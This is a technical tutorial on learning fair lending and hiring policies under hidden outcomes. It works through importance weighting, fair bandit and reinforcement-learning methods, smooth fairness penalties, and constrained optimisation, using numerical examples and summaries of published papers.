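A bank finds out whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan. It can still compute a demographic parity gap from its decisions alone, but an equal opportunity gap also requires the number of people in each group who would repay, including those the bank refused. The bank's decisions can also change who applies next year and how likely they are to repay. Most experiments on fixed datasets avoid both problems, because the data contain a label for everyone and never change.

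### Estimating a true positive rate from approved loans

Suppose a bank sorts applicants into high and low scorers. It approves high scorers with probability 0.9 and low scorers with probability 0.1.

| Group | High scorers | High scorers who would repay | Low scorers | Low scorers who would repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 80 | 100 | 40 |
| B | 50 | 40 | 150 | 60 |

On average, the bank sees 72 + 4 = 76 repaid loans in A and 36 + 6 = 42 in B. The true positive rates are 76/120 = 0.63 and 42/100 = 0.42, a gap of 0.21. But the bank doesn't know that A has 120 people who would repay and B has 100. If it counted only the repayers it has seen, both rates would be 1, because it approved them all.

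**Importance weighting** estimates the missing totals by dividing each repaid loan by the probability that the bank approved it. A repaid loan to a low scorer counts as 1/0.1 = 10 people, since the bank refused about nine similar applicants for each one it approved. The estimates are 72/0.9 + 4/0.1 = 120 for A and 36/0.9 + 6/0.1 = 100 for B. FULTR corrects clicks for position in the same way.

The method can also evaluate a policy that the bank hasn't tried. If the new policy would approve low scorers with probability 0.5 instead of 0.1, each repaid loan to a low scorer counts as 0.5/0.1 = 5 approved repayers. PPO uses the same ratio of new to old probabilities.

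Importance weighting fails if the bank never approves some kinds of applicant. If it refused all low scorers, the weighted totals of repayers would be 80 and 40, so the estimated true positive rates would be 72/80 and 36/40. Both equal 0.90, so the estimated gap would be zero, even though the true rates are 0.60 and 0.36. More data of the same kind would not reveal the error. The bank could only work out that A's rate is between 0.40 and 0.90, because anywhere from none to all of A's 100 low scorers might repay.

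Rare approvals avoid this bias but make the estimate noisy. With an approval probability of 0.1, the estimated number of low-scoring repayers in A has a standard deviation of 19 around the true value of 40. Raising the probability to 0.3 cuts the standard deviation to about 10, but the bank would lend to 18 low-scoring defaulters in A instead of 6.

A policy-gradient learner can do without some of the missing outcomes. Suppose a bank's reward is 1 for a correct lending decision and 0 for a wrong one. The bank can't compute the reward for a refusal, because it doesn't know whether the applicant would have repaid. But it can use a reward that has 1 subtracted for every applicant who would default, whether approved or refused. This subtraction is a baseline, which doesn't change the average update because it doesn't depend on the decision. The new reward is 1 for an approved applicant who repays,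 −1 for an approved applicant who defaults, and 0 for every refusal, so the bank doesn't need the outcomes of the people it refused.

Per-decision credit for equal opportunity likewise rewards only approvals of people who repay. The bank needs importance weighting only to estimate the number of repayers in each group. It uses these estimates to set the size of each credit and to identify which group has the lower approval rate among repayers.

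### Staying fair while learning

A learner trained with a fairness reward can treat people unfairly while it is still learning. *Equal Opportunity in Online Classification with Partial Feedback* (Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues, 2020) requires a lender to be fair from the first applicant. It limits the difference between two groups' false positive rates to about γ, and shows that the same results hold for the difference in false negative rates, which is the same size as the equal opportunity gap. The limit applies to the true population, which the lender knows almost nothing about at first.

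Their solution is to begin by approving everybody. Both false positive rates are then 1, so the gap is exactly zero, and the lender sees every outcome. Refusing everybody would be just as fair but would teach the lender nothing. The algorithm has three steps:

1. Approve roughly the first √T of the T applicants.
2. Use their outcomes to find the policies with a small enough measured gap. Each policy is a random mixture of at most two classifiers, which is all an optimal policy needs when there is only one fairness constraint.
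3. Run a contextual bandit algorithm over these policies. It estimates their error rates by importance weighting, and always keeps a small probability of each decision.

Bechavod and colleagues measure regret, the number of extra mistakes compared with the best policy whose gap is at most γ. A longer first step tightens the fairness guarantee but increases the regret. For any α from 1/4 to 1/2, the regret grows like T^(2α), while the gap can exceed γ by an amount that shrinks like T^(−α). The table shows these quantities for T = 1,000,000 applicants, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors.

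| α | Extra mistakes | Excess gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 1,000 | 0.032 |
| 1/3 | 10,000 | 0.01 |
| 1/2 | 1,000,000 | 0.001 |

To make the excess gap ten times smaller, the lender must therefore make a hundred times as many mistakes. Bechavod and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do better in general. They construct two nearly identical populations and two accurate classifiers, each fair in only one of the populations. Telling the populations apart takes about 1/g² applicants, where g is the permitted gap. Until then, the lender can't safely use either classifier, so most of the time it must approve everybody or refuse everybody.

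### A safety test instead of a weighted reward

With a weighted reward, a large enough gain in accuracy can outweigh any amount of unfairness. *Offline Contextual Bandits with High Probability Fairness Guarantees* (Metevier, Giguere and colleagues, 2019) proposes an algorithm, RobinHood, that rules this out. It learns from a fixed record of past decisions. The user writes each fairness requirement as a quantity g that must not exceed zero, such as the gap in false positive rates minus 0.1. The user also chooses δ, the highest acceptable probability of receiving an unfair policy.

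RobinHood works as follows:

1. Split the training data into a search set and a test set. In the experiments, these contained 40% and 60% of the data.
2. Look for a policy with a high expected reward on the search set. A policy that seems likely to fail the safety test gets a score below that of any policy that seems likely to pass, and the score falls further as the predicted violation grows.
3. Use the test set to compute an upper confidence bound on g for the chosen policy. If the bound is zero or less, return the policy. Otherwise return "no solution found".

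Suppose δ is 0.05 and the chosen policy has measured false positive rates of 0.22 and 0.18. With 500 defaulters per group in the test set, Hoeffding's inequality puts each true rate within 0.066 of its measured value. The gap could be as large as 0.04 + 2 × 0.066 = 0.17, above the limit of 0.1, so RobinHood returns no solution. With 5,000 defaulters per group, the margin is 0.021 and the gap is at most 0.08, so the same policy passes.

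Metevier and colleagues prove that the probability of returning an unfair policy is at most δ. They also prove that if some policy meets the requirement with room to spare, RobinHood will almost certainly return a policy given enough data. The bound on unfair policies depends on keeping the test set out of the search, since a search through thousands of policies will find some that look fair by luck. A bank that kept changing the settings and rerunning the test on the same data until a policy passed would lose this guarantee.

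Hidden outcomes make the test harder to pass because importance weights widen the range of the values being averaged, and Hoeffding's margin is proportional to that range. If the weights reach 10, the margin is ten times as wide, so the bank needs a hundred times as much data to get the same margin. Student's t-test usually gives narrower margins. In the example with 500 defaulters per group, it lowers the upper bound on the gap from 0.17 to 0.12. But it assumes that the averages are normally distributed, so the guarantee is only approximate.

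Metevier and colleagues tested RobinHood on a tutoring system, loan approval and the prediction of reoffending. The tutoring test included a user study and several custom fairness definitions. In all three cases, RobinHood found fair policies that performed about as well as those of other bandit algorithms. The loan test used the German Credit dataset, so any guarantee about men and women is only as reliable as the dataset's record of sex.

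RobinHood searches for policies with an evolution strategy, a black-box method. *Group-Sensitive Offline Contextual Bandits* (2025) argues that this makes RobinHood hard to apply to large datasets with many features.

### Why individual fairness can slow learning

Unlike a gap in false positive rates, individual fairness can be checked without outcome data. A bank can confirm that similar applicants have similar approval probabilities without knowing whether any of them would repay. Even so, *Optimal Learning in Fairness-Aware Contextual Bandits* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that an individual fairness constraint can make learning much slower.

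They study two actions whose expected rewards are linear functions of d features. If p(x) is the probability of approval, the condition of Dwork and colleagues becomes

|p(x) − p(x′)| ≤ L‖x − x′‖

where L is a constant and ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between two applicants. Without this constraint, the best policy approves everyone on one side of a flat boundary and refuses everyone on the other, so the learner only has to locate the boundary. With the constraint, the approval probability has to rise gradually, and the learner also has to find the best place for the slope.

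Suppose applicants have a single score x between 0 and 1, approving an applicant is worth x − 0.5, and L is 5. The approval probability can then rise from 0 to 1 only over a score range of at least 0.2. If applicants are evenly spread, the best policy raises the probability between scores of 0.4 and 0.6. If there are nine times as many applicants just above 0.5 as just below it, the best range is 0.35 to 0.55, because the bank loses more by refusing good applicants than by approving bad ones. The learner therefore has to know how many applicants are on each side of the boundary.

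With one score, the boundary is a single point. With d features it is a surface with d − 1 dimensions, and the best approval probability can vary from place to place on it. Xue and colleagues prove that regret then grows like

√T + T^((d−2)/(d−1)) when d is at least 4

compared with √T without the constraint. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, a million applicants give 1,000 for the first term. The second term is 10,000 with four features and about 215,000 with ten. They also prove that no algorithm can grow more slowly when distance is the sum of the differences between features. The comparison is with the best fair policy, so this regret is the cost of learning how to be fair, on top of any reward that the fair policy gives up.

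The constraint also helps the bank by forcing it to randomly approve some people just below the boundary, which reveals outcomes it would otherwise never see. One of the algorithms Xue and colleagues propose relies on this randomness instead of exploring deliberately.

### How closing a gap can widen it later

Suppose groups A and B each have 100 applicants, and a bank would normally approve 60 in A and 40 in B. To close the gap, it approves 20 more people in B. Next year it will again approve 60 in A. Of the extra 20 people in B, 10 would qualify next year even if the bank didn't lend to them now. If it lends to all 20, those who repay will qualify next year and those who default will not.

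| Decision this year | Gap this year | Approvals in B next year | Gap next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra loans | 0.20 | 50 | 0.10 |
| 20 extra loans, 5 repaid | 0 | 45 | 0.15 |
| 20 extra loans, 15 repaid | 0 | 55 | 0.05 |

A reward based on this year's gap is the same in the last two rows, although the extra loans harm group B's prospects in one and improve them in the other. The better choice also depends on how far ahead the bank looks. If only 5 loans are repaid and next year's extra gap of 0.05 persists, it takes four years to offset the 0.20 that the bank closed this year.

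Equal decisions can also have unequal effects within a single year. Bian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Double Fairness Policy Learning*, distinguish fairness in actions from fairness in outcomes. In data from a job-training programme, they found that one demographic group was nearly 20% less likely to get an internship than another. They suggest that problems such as transport or caring for relatives can stop people from benefiting equally even when a programme admits them equally.

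Sometimes no policy can achieve both kinds of fairness. Suppose training raises the chance of a job from 0.2 to 0.5 in group A and from 0.1 to 0.3 in group B. Admitting the same share of each group always leaves B with a lower chance of a job. Admitting everyone in B and a third of A gives both groups a chance of 0.3, but the admission rates then differ greatly. Bian and colleagues therefore treat the two kinds of fairness and the decision-maker's own reward as three separate objectives.

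### Limiting total unfairness over time

*Long-Term Fairness with Unknown Dynamics* (Yin, Raab and colleagues, 2023) uses reinforcement learning for cases where a bank can't plan ahead because it doesn't know how its loans will affect applicants. The state is the whole population's distribution of features, true labels and groups. The action is a classifier, which in the experiments is an approval threshold for each group. After the population responds, the learner chooses new thresholds.

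Each step has a loss, which depends on prediction quality, and a disparity, such as half the squared difference between the groups' approval rates. The learner maximises the total of (1 − loss) over H steps while keeping the total of (1 − disparity) above a chosen minimum. Because the fairness constraint applies to the total, a large gap in one step is acceptable if it leads to smaller gaps later.

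The disparity can also be the difference between the groups' qualification rates. In a bandit, this difference would contribute the same amount to the reward whatever the decision, because today's decision can't change how many people are qualified today. In full reinforcement learning, it affects which thresholds earn more reward over time, since today's thresholds influence who is qualified later.

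Yin and colleagues tested two algorithms:

- **L-UCBFair** predicts the future reward and future fairness of each choice of thresholds, and favours choices with a high value of reward + ν × fairness. After each episode, it raises ν if fairness was too low and lowers it if there was fairness to spare. Over K episodes, the total shortfalls in reward and fairness grow at most like √K, so the average shortfall per episode approaches zero. The proof assumes that the population's response is linear in a known set of features.
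- **R-TD3** has no such guarantee. It applies a standard deep RL method to the sum of (1 − t/H) × loss + (t/H) × disparity, where t is the step. In an episode of 150 steps, fairness has a weight of 10% at step 15 and 100% at the end, so the learner can accept early gaps that pay off later.

All the populations were simulated, some with artificial features and others with features fitted to Adult. In the simulation based on Adult, a baseline that balanced accuracy and fairness one step at a time increasingly violated demographic parity. Both RL methods led to high qualification rates in both groups and a lower average loss over 150 steps. In another test, adding the fairness term to R-TD3 reduced the total disparity but increased the total loss.

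These results depend on how the simulated people behave. In the simulation, approving more people made fewer of them qualify later, so the learner did well by being strict at first. If loans helped people qualify, the best policy might be to start out lenient. The main comparison also rewarded approving qualified people but did not penalize approving unqualified ones. A bank that ignored the future would therefore approve as many people as possible, which is the worst policy in that simulation. A baseline penalized for bad loans would be harder to beat.

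Yin and colleagues also assume that the learner can observe the whole state, including the share of each group that is qualified. A real lender would have to estimate that share from the loans it approved. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can truly validate such methods without trying them on real populations, which may be unethical.

### A fairness penalty in the PPO loss

*Fairness Aware Reinforcement Learning via Proximal Policy Optimization* (La Malfa, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines fairness by the rewards that the learning agents themselves receive. The test is a game in which agents plant, ripen and eat red or blue berries. Half the agents have a simulated impairment that lets them move only every second turn. Demographic parity here means that agents with and without the impairment have equal expected total rewards over a 3,000-step episode.

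Their method, fair-PPO, adds a penalty to the PPO loss:

α × Σ |difference in total rewards| + β × Σ |difference in predicted rewards|

The sums are over pairs of agents, one with the impairment and one without. The predicted rewards come from PPO's critics. La Malfa and colleagues trained policies with α and β between 0 and 1 and tested each in 1,000 new games. The table shows the four policies that did best on demographic parity, with each group's rewards as a percentage of what it earned under ordinary PPO.

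| Remaining disparity | α | β | Reward kept, without impairment | Reward kept, with impairment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.23 | 0 | 0.25 | 44% | 47% |
| 0.26 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 48% | 50% |
| 0.29 | 1 | 1 | 53% | 53% |
| 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 55% | 56% |

Disparity fell by up to 50–60%, but so did everyone's rewards. Halving both groups' rewards also halves the difference between them, so much of the apparent gain in fairness may come from agents collecting fewer berries. With α and β both equal to 1, each group kept 53% of its rewards, so the impaired agents earned the same fraction of what the others earned as before. A reward based on the ratio between the groups would not have increased.

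The role of the α term is unclear. It uses the total rewards that agents have already received, which PPO treats as constants when it differentiates the loss, so the term's gradient is zero. According to the printed formula, a run with β = 0 should therefore behave like ordinary PPO. But when La Malfa and colleagues measured parity among agents who preferred the same colour of berry, the run with α = 1 and β = 0 was one of the fairest, and its agents lost 55–57% of their rewards. Either the code differs from the formula or the results vary a lot between runs.

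The β term does have a gradient, but it acts on the critics. The easiest way to reduce the term is to make the critics predict equal rewards for both kinds of agent, even if the agents earn different amounts. This can affect the agents' behaviour only indirectly, by distorting the advantages or by changing any parameters that the critic and policy share. To penalise the difference in total rewards properly, the designer would have to include that difference in the reward and let PPO estimate the gradient from sampled actions.

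### Fairness over a sliding window

An employer usually considers one applicant at a time, and a gap between groups can't be measured from a single decision. In *Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)*, Cimpean, Orzan and colleagues (2025) compute the gap from a sliding window of recent decisions, such as the last 500 or 1,000. At every step, the learner receives the ordinary reward and, as separate numbers, the negatives of one or more fairness gaps.

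Keeping the numbers separate lets the designer train without first choosing λ. FAReL uses a Pareto Conditioned Network, a neural network that takes the current state, the total the user wants for each reward, and the number of steps left. It learns by imitating past decisions that achieved similar totals. After training, the user can ask for different combinations of performance and fairness.

Cimpean and colleagues tested FAReL on simulations of hiring and fraud detection. In the hiring task, the learner has at most 1,000 steps to build a team of 100 from applicants modelled on the Belgian population. An agent trained only for performance reached a maximum reward of 46.5. The table shows FAReL's counterpart to that agent and three policies trained with fairness objectives. The gap and the individual unfairness are totals over an episode.

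| Training objectives | Reward below maximum | Demographic parity gap | Individual unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance only | 0.0 | 1.1 | 135 |
| Performance, equal opportunity, consistency | 17.1 | 0.7 | 83 |
| Performance, demographic parity, individual fairness | 20.9 | 1.3 | 77 |
| Performance, demographic parity, individual fairness | 26.4 | 0.4 | 49 |

The policy trained only for performance already had a tiny demographic parity gap. The total of 1.1 averages about 0.001 per step if the episode lasted 1,000 steps. Most of the improvement was therefore in individual fairness. For a window of 1,000 decisions, the policies that Cimpean and colleagues list perform 17 to 49 points below the maximum of 46.5, a loss of at least 37%, although they describe the loss as minor.

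In the fraud task, the agent must choose which credit card transactions to check while treating customers from two continents equally. The choice of window mattered more than in the hiring task, and longer windows led to smaller gaps between the continents. A long window can still hide a short period of unfair treatment, although shortening it can mean missing a small bias that persists for months.

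FAReL's simulators also supply the correct decision for every applicant. A real employer learns how well people perform only by hiring them, so Cimpean and colleagues suggest estimating the missing outcomes with a model trained on earlier data.

### Why a gap over a history is not an ordinary reward

Standard RL methods assume the reward depends only on the current state and action. A gap computed from past decisions breaks this assumption unless the state includes those decisions. Suppose an employer has considered ten men and ten women, and a woman applies next. The table shows the gap after each possible decision, for two histories.

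| Hired so far | Gap if it hires her | Gap if it rejects her |
|---|---|---|
| 6 men, 4 women | 0.145 | 0.236 |
| 4 men, 6 women | 0.236 | 0.145 |

If the learner sees only the applicant, and the two histories are equally common, hiring and rejecting her have the same average reward. The fairness reward then gives the learner no reason to prefer either decision, although one is clearly better once the history is known.

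A sliding window also spreads the effect of a decision over time. With a window of 1,000, hiring someone today affects the next 1,000 gaps, so the employer needs full reinforcement learning even if its decisions don't affect who applies. Adding up the gaps can also give a different result from measuring one gap over the whole period. If an employer favours men by 0.2 in one month and women by 0.2 in the next, the average size of the monthly gap is 0.2, but the gap over both months is zero if the same numbers of men and women apply each month.

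**Adding the history to the state** shows the learner which group is behind. For demographic parity over a whole episode, four counts are enough: the number of applicants and the number hired in each group. A sliding window also requires the order of the decisions, because the oldest one drops out next. FAReL's network gets a partial summary of the history, since its inputs include how much more of each reward the user wants. But the gaps between groups are absolute values, so this input doesn't show which group is ahead.

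This remedy can conflict with individual fairness. In the example, the learner would hire the woman after one history and reject an identical woman after the other, so an applicant's chances would depend on who happened to apply before her.

**Rewarding the gap at the end of an episode** avoids overlapping windows. REINFORCE can learn from such a reward, as it does for image generators, but every decision gets the same reward, so the gradient estimates are very noisy. If the state includes the counts, the designer can instead reward each change in the gap as it happens. For example, if the gap goes from 0.30 to 0.25 and then to 0.28, the rewards are +0.05 and −0.03, which add up to the total improvement of 0.02.

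**Using long-run averages** turns the gap in approval rates back into ordinary per-decision rewards. The learner keeps running estimates of the two groups' approval rates and uses them only to decide which group's rate is higher. Each approval then earns the same reward as in a batch, with the group's size replaced by its share of all applicants. Between updates of the estimates, the reward depends only on the current applicant and decision. When decisions also change the population, the learner adds up rewards over later steps, so an approval gets credit for the future approvals it makes possible.

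A policy trained this way can treat identical applicants alike regardless of what happened earlier, but the gap between groups' approval rates is small only in the long run. If the policy gives every applicant a 50% chance of approval and 50 people per group apply each month, a regulator who checks monthly will still find an average gap of about 0.08.

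## When is a fairness reward better than a smooth fairness penalty?

For a classifier that approves or refuses loans, a smooth penalty is usually better. If the bank draws each decision at random from the classifier's probabilities, the designer can calculate the gradient that a policy-gradient method would estimate by sampling, so sampling only adds noise. Sampling is useful despite the noise when a model has too many possible outputs to sum over, when the fairness measure is a black box, or when the bank sees the outcomes of only some decisions.

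If the bank uses a fixed threshold, the designer has to replace the counted gap with a smooth stand-in. A poor stand-in can be zero while the counted gap is large.

### Three stand-ins for a count

Let f(x) be an applicant's score minus the threshold, so that the bank approves when f(x) is positive. A smooth penalty replaces the count's jump from 0 to 1 at the threshold with another function φ:

smooth gap = |average of φ(f(x)) in A − average of φ(f(x)) in B|

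Researchers commonly choose φ in one of these ways:

- **Covariance between group and score** uses φ(f) = f. Papers usually write it as (1/N) Σ (zᵢ − z̄) f(xᵢ), where N is the number of applicants, zᵢ is 1 in group A and 0 in group B, and z̄ is the average of zᵢ. This equals n_A n_B/N² times the difference between the groups' average scores.
- **Sigmoid-softened counts** use φ(f) = 1/(1 + e^(−wf)), where w sets how steeply the curve rises around the threshold.
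- **Average predicted probabilities** use the model's own probability of approval. In logistic regression, this is the sigmoid with w = 1.

### What the covariance misses

In the earlier example of eight applicants, group A's scores average 0.5 and group B's average 0.4. The difference between the averages is 0.1 at every threshold, but the counted gap switches between 0 and 0.25 as the threshold moves. *Too Relaxed to Be Fair* (Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg, 2020) proves the general result that adding the same constant to every score never changes a linear penalty, although it can change who gets approved.

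A single extreme score can also hide a gap in approvals. Suppose training raises the score of B's best applicant from 0.7 to 1.1. Both groups now average 0.5, so the covariance is zero. But at a threshold of 0.55, the bank was already approving that applicant, so it still approves two people in A and one in B.

Flexible models can easily reach such solutions because they can change a few people's scores without affecting the rest. Lohaus and colleagues trained flexible classifiers on 1,000 people from Adult with various limits on the linear penalty. Tightening the limit reduced the counted gap only when strong regularisation kept the model simple. *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) reports that simple models also gave extreme scores to 7.6% of people in Adult and 5.1% in COMPAS, almost all on the favourable side of the threshold.

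Another approach is to bound the counted gap above and below with smooth functions. Lohaus and colleagues tried a published version of this on a small artificial dataset. When they allowed a gap of up to 1.13 in either direction, no classifier could satisfy both bounds. The counted gap can't exceed 1, so any limit strict enough to restrict it left no solution.

### Steeper curves

A sigmoid limits the influence of extreme scores, since no one can contribute more than 1. Making it steeper brings it closer to a count, but eventually it becomes just as flat. The table shows this for the eight applicants at a threshold of 0.55. The last column shows how fast the smooth gap falls as the score of B's third applicant rises from 0.50.

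| Steepness w | Smooth gap | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.59 |
| 50 | 0.21 | 0.88 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| 200 | 0.25 | 0.002 |
| True count | 0.25 | 0 |

The smooth gap is a tenth of the true gap at w = 1. Raising w to 200 makes it almost exactly right but leaves hardly any gradient for raising the score that would close the gap.

Yao and colleagues compared several penalties on linear classifiers. They chose w from five values between 1 and 16, based on how fair the results were on validation data. The table shows the counted demographic parity gap on test data.

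| Penalty | Adult | Bank Marketing | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.182 | 0.192 | 0.281 |
| Linear (covariance) | 0.060 | 0.037 | 0.039 |
| Sigmoid, w = 1 | 0.033 | 0.021 | 0.034 |
| Sigmoid, w chosen on validation data | 0.029 | 0.014 | 0.030 |

On each dataset, the three penalised classifiers had accuracies within a percentage point of one another. The linear penalty removed at least two thirds of the gap, so its faults matter less for simple models than the theory might suggest. The sigmoids did even better on Adult, but on COMPAS and Bank Marketing the differences between penalties were smaller than the typical variation between runs.

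Khatti, Robinson and Curtis (2025), in *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates*, used steeper curves and replaced the penalty with a firm limit. They required each group's approval rate to be at least a fraction δ of the other's, then calculated the fraction achieved by the classifier's actual decisions. With an ordinary sigmoid, it fell far short of the requested δ on both Adult and a dataset of law students, but with a steeper curve (w = 50) it almost matched.

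Khatti and colleagues also tried a penalty on the same smooth measure. On the law data, raising the penalty's weight sometimes made the classifier less fair, and the effect was hard to predict. Firm limits avoid the need to tune this weight but take more computation. A run on Adult took over six hours on a laptop with their own smooth step, compared with two and a half hours with the covariance.

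A firm limit on fairness can still produce a useless classifier. When Khatti and colleagues combined the limit on approval rates with a second fairness limit on the Adult dataset, accuracy fell to 75.7%. Predicting a low income for everyone in the training data would have been 75.6% accurate. The smooth measure worked as intended, since the counted decisions met both limits almost exactly, but the classifier gave nearly everyone the same answer.

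### The exact gradient for random decisions

The average predicted probability only approximates the approval rate of a bank that uses a threshold, but it equals the expected approval rate of a bank that approves each applicant at random with the predicted probability p(x).

If the designer can write down the expected reward, there is no need to estimate its gradient from samples. Suppose A has the higher expected approval rate and the penalty is λ times the gap. If a sigmoid turns scores into probabilities, the exact update to an applicant's score is

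−λ p(1 − p)/n_A in group A, and +λ p(1 − p)/n_B in group B

In the earlier example with 50 people per group and approval probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, this gives an update of −0.0042λ for an applicant in A. The shared reward and per-decision credit both give the same update on average. To estimate it by sampling with a standard error of 10%, the learner would need about 43 batches with per-decision credit, or about 10,000 with a shared reward and the average reward as a baseline. The exact calculation uses the probabilities the model has already produced.

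Other parts of the objective are just as easy to calculate. The expected accuracy on an applicant is p if the applicant would repay and 1 − p otherwise. Averaging p over the repayers in each group gives the group's expected true positive rate, and the difference between the groups' rates is the equal opportunity gap. Adding Σ p(1 − p)/n² for each group to the squared gap reproduces the shared squared reward, including its extra penalty for randomness.

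This also holds for more than two decisions. A classifier that chooses among 28 professions has 28 probabilities per person, so the sum over them is still short. The KL divergence that Hu and Rangwala used for individual fairness also has an exact gradient.

### When sampling is worth the noise

Tasks that output rankings, images or text have too many possible outputs to sum over, although researchers have found differentiable alternatives for some of them. For ordinary classifiers, the stronger reason to use sampling is that the designer may have a fairness measure they can run but not differentiate.

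If the program scores one decision at a time, the designer can run it twice for each applicant, once for approval and once for refusal, and calculate the exact gradient of the expected score from the two results. If it scores a whole batch, an exact calculation would generally require running it on every possible combination of decisions, and 100 applicants have 2¹⁰⁰ of them. Sampling is then the only practical way to estimate the gradient.

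When outcomes are hidden, only the part of the objective that depends on them needs sampling. Demographic parity doesn't depend on repayment, so the bank can add the exact gradient of the parity penalty to a sampled gradient for repayment. This avoids the noise of a sampled fairness reward.

Full reinforcement learning is harder to replace with a smooth penalty. If today's approvals change who applies next year in ways the bank can't predict, it has no formula for the expected future gap. It could build a differentiable model of how applicants respond, but the penalty would be only as accurate as that model.

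### When rounding undoes the training

Fairness rewards and smooth penalties can both fail when the bank replaces random decisions with firm ones. In the earlier example, everyone in group A had an approval probability of 0.51 and everyone in group B had 0.49. A cut-off at 0.5 approved all of group A and none of group B, so an expected gap of 0.02 became a counted gap of 1. If the probabilities were 0.8 and 0.2 before training, then training cut the expected gap from 0.6 to 0.02 without changing any firm decisions.

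A policy gradient wouldn't prevent this, because the decisions it samples during training have an average gap of 0.02. An exact gradient reduces the same quantity, so it reaches the same result with less noise. Rounding can also remove a gap. Probabilities of 0.99 and 0.51 have an expected gap of 0.48, but after rounding, the bank would approve everyone in both groups.

A steep sigmoid helps because most people's values are then close to 0 or 1, so rounding changes little. Suppose every value is within γ of 0 or 1, and the smooth gap is at most ε. Rounding changes each group's average by at most γ, so the counted gap is at most

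ε + 2γ

Yao and colleagues give a bound of ε/2 + γ, and Khatti and colleagues give ε + γ, but the example shows that both are too small. In it, ε is 0.02 and γ is 0.49, so the published bounds are 0.50 and 0.51, while the true gap and the correct bound are both exactly 1. The mistake matters much less when the curve is steep, since for γ = 0.01 the correct bound adds only 0.02 to the smooth gap.

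The bank could also keep the lottery. To stop people from reapplying until they win, it could compute each random number from the applicant's identity, so that the same person always gets the same answer. If it wants a firm threshold instead, it should measure the gap at that threshold before using the classifier.

### Using the true count to set the penalty

A designer can use a smooth penalty to train the model and the true count to decide how strong that penalty should be. Lohaus and colleagues do this by minimising

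prediction loss + λ × R + β × regularisation

where R is a smooth gap without the absolute value. A small λ might leave A ahead, and a large one might put B ahead. They prove that under fairly mild technical conditions, the true gap changes continuously with λ, so it must pass through zero somewhere in between. The designer trains a classifier, counts its gap, and adjusts λ accordingly. On a finite dataset the count still moves in jumps, so the result is fair only up to sampling error.

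**Reductions**, a method that Agarwal and colleagues published in 2018, turn fair classification into a series of ordinary weighted classification problems. Suppose the bank wants A's approval rate to exceed B's by no more than a limit c. The algorithm attaches a multiplier λ to this requirement and proceeds as follows:

1. Start with λ = 0.
2. Find the classifier that minimises the error rate plus λ × (A's approval rate − B's approval rate).
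3. Count that classifier's decisions. Raise λ if the difference exceeds c, and lower it if there is room to spare, but never below zero.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, and keep all the classifiers. To decide a case, pick one of them at random.

Once λ is fixed, the gap between groups in the second step splits into a separate term for each approval. An approval in A adds a penalty of λ/n_A, and one in B adds a reward of λ/n_B. These are the same credits as in a policy gradient, but here the designer uses them to change the weights and labels of the training examples. The table shows the result for the eight applicants, where each mistake adds a penalty of 1/8.

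| Applicant | λ = 0 | λ = 0.2 | λ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, would repay | approve, 0.125 | approve, 0.075 | refuse, 0.025 |
| A, would default | refuse, 0.125 | refuse, 0.175 | refuse, 0.275 |
| B, would repay | approve, 0.125 | approve, 0.175 | approve, 0.275 |
| B, would default | refuse, 0.125 | refuse, 0.075 | approve, 0.025 |

Any program that accepts weighted examples can train on this table. At λ = 0.6, the fairness adjustment for an approval exceeds the penalty for a mistake, so A's repayers get the label "refuse" and B's defaulters get the label "approve". These labels have low weights, so labels with higher weights will override them if they conflict.

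Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan (2018), in *Two-Player Games for Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization*, analyse a very similar algorithm that also covers neural networks. They prove that the average error and the violation of the limits shrink in proportion to 1/√T over T rounds, apart from an allowance for imperfect training in step 2, so halving this part of the error takes four times as many rounds. The proof assumes that step 2 finds a nearly optimal classifier, an assumption they call unrealistic. In practice, the program approximates this step by minimising a smooth loss on the weighted examples. If the approximation is poor, the count in step 3 corrects λ.

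The classifier must be chosen at random because sometimes no single λ works. Just below some value of λ, the best classifier might favour A by 0.25, and just above it, another might favour B by 0.25. Using each half the time gives an average gap of zero. The bank should draw a new classifier for every applicant, since drawing one each morning would produce a gap of 0.25 every day. A majority vote among the classifiers would remove the randomness from the decisions, but it could bring back the rounding problem.

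Keeping hundreds of neural networks would be impractical. Cotter and colleagues prove that a mixture of at most m + 1 networks is enough for m requirements. Limiting the gap in both directions takes two requirements, so the bank needs at most three.

### The proxy-Lagrangian

The same paper proposes the **proxy-Lagrangian**, a version for models that learn by gradient descent. Updating the model's parameters requires the derivative of the fairness gap with respect to those parameters. Updating the multiplier requires only the gap's value, because the derivative of λ × gap with respect to λ is the gap itself. The multiplier update can therefore use a gap computed from counts.

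Let g₀ be the prediction loss, gᵢ the amount by which the counted decisions break requirement i, and g̃ᵢ a smooth function that is never smaller than gᵢ. The weights λ₁, λ₂ and so on are positive or zero and add up to 1. The model's parameters change to lower

λ₁ g₀ + Σ λᵢ₊₁ g̃ᵢ

while the weights change to raise

Σ λᵢ₊₁ gᵢ

One round of training goes like this:

1. Compute the loss and the smooth violations on the training data, and move the parameters down the gradient of their weighted sum.
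2. Count the decisions to find the true violations.
3. Give more weight to requirements that the counted decisions break, and less to those they satisfy.
4. Save the parameters for the final mixture.

The smooth function determines the direction the parameters move, but the counts determine how heavily it is weighted. The weights stop rising once the true requirement is met, so if the smooth function exaggerates the gap, the model doesn't have to satisfy the exaggerated version. This avoids the difficulty that Lohaus and colleagues found when they imposed smooth bounds directly.

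The two sets of updates optimize different objectives, so the usual proof that such a game converges doesn't apply. Cotter and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee, which requires a stricter rule for updating the weights than the ordinary version does. The result is again a random mixture of at most m + 1 models that approximately meets the counted requirements on average.

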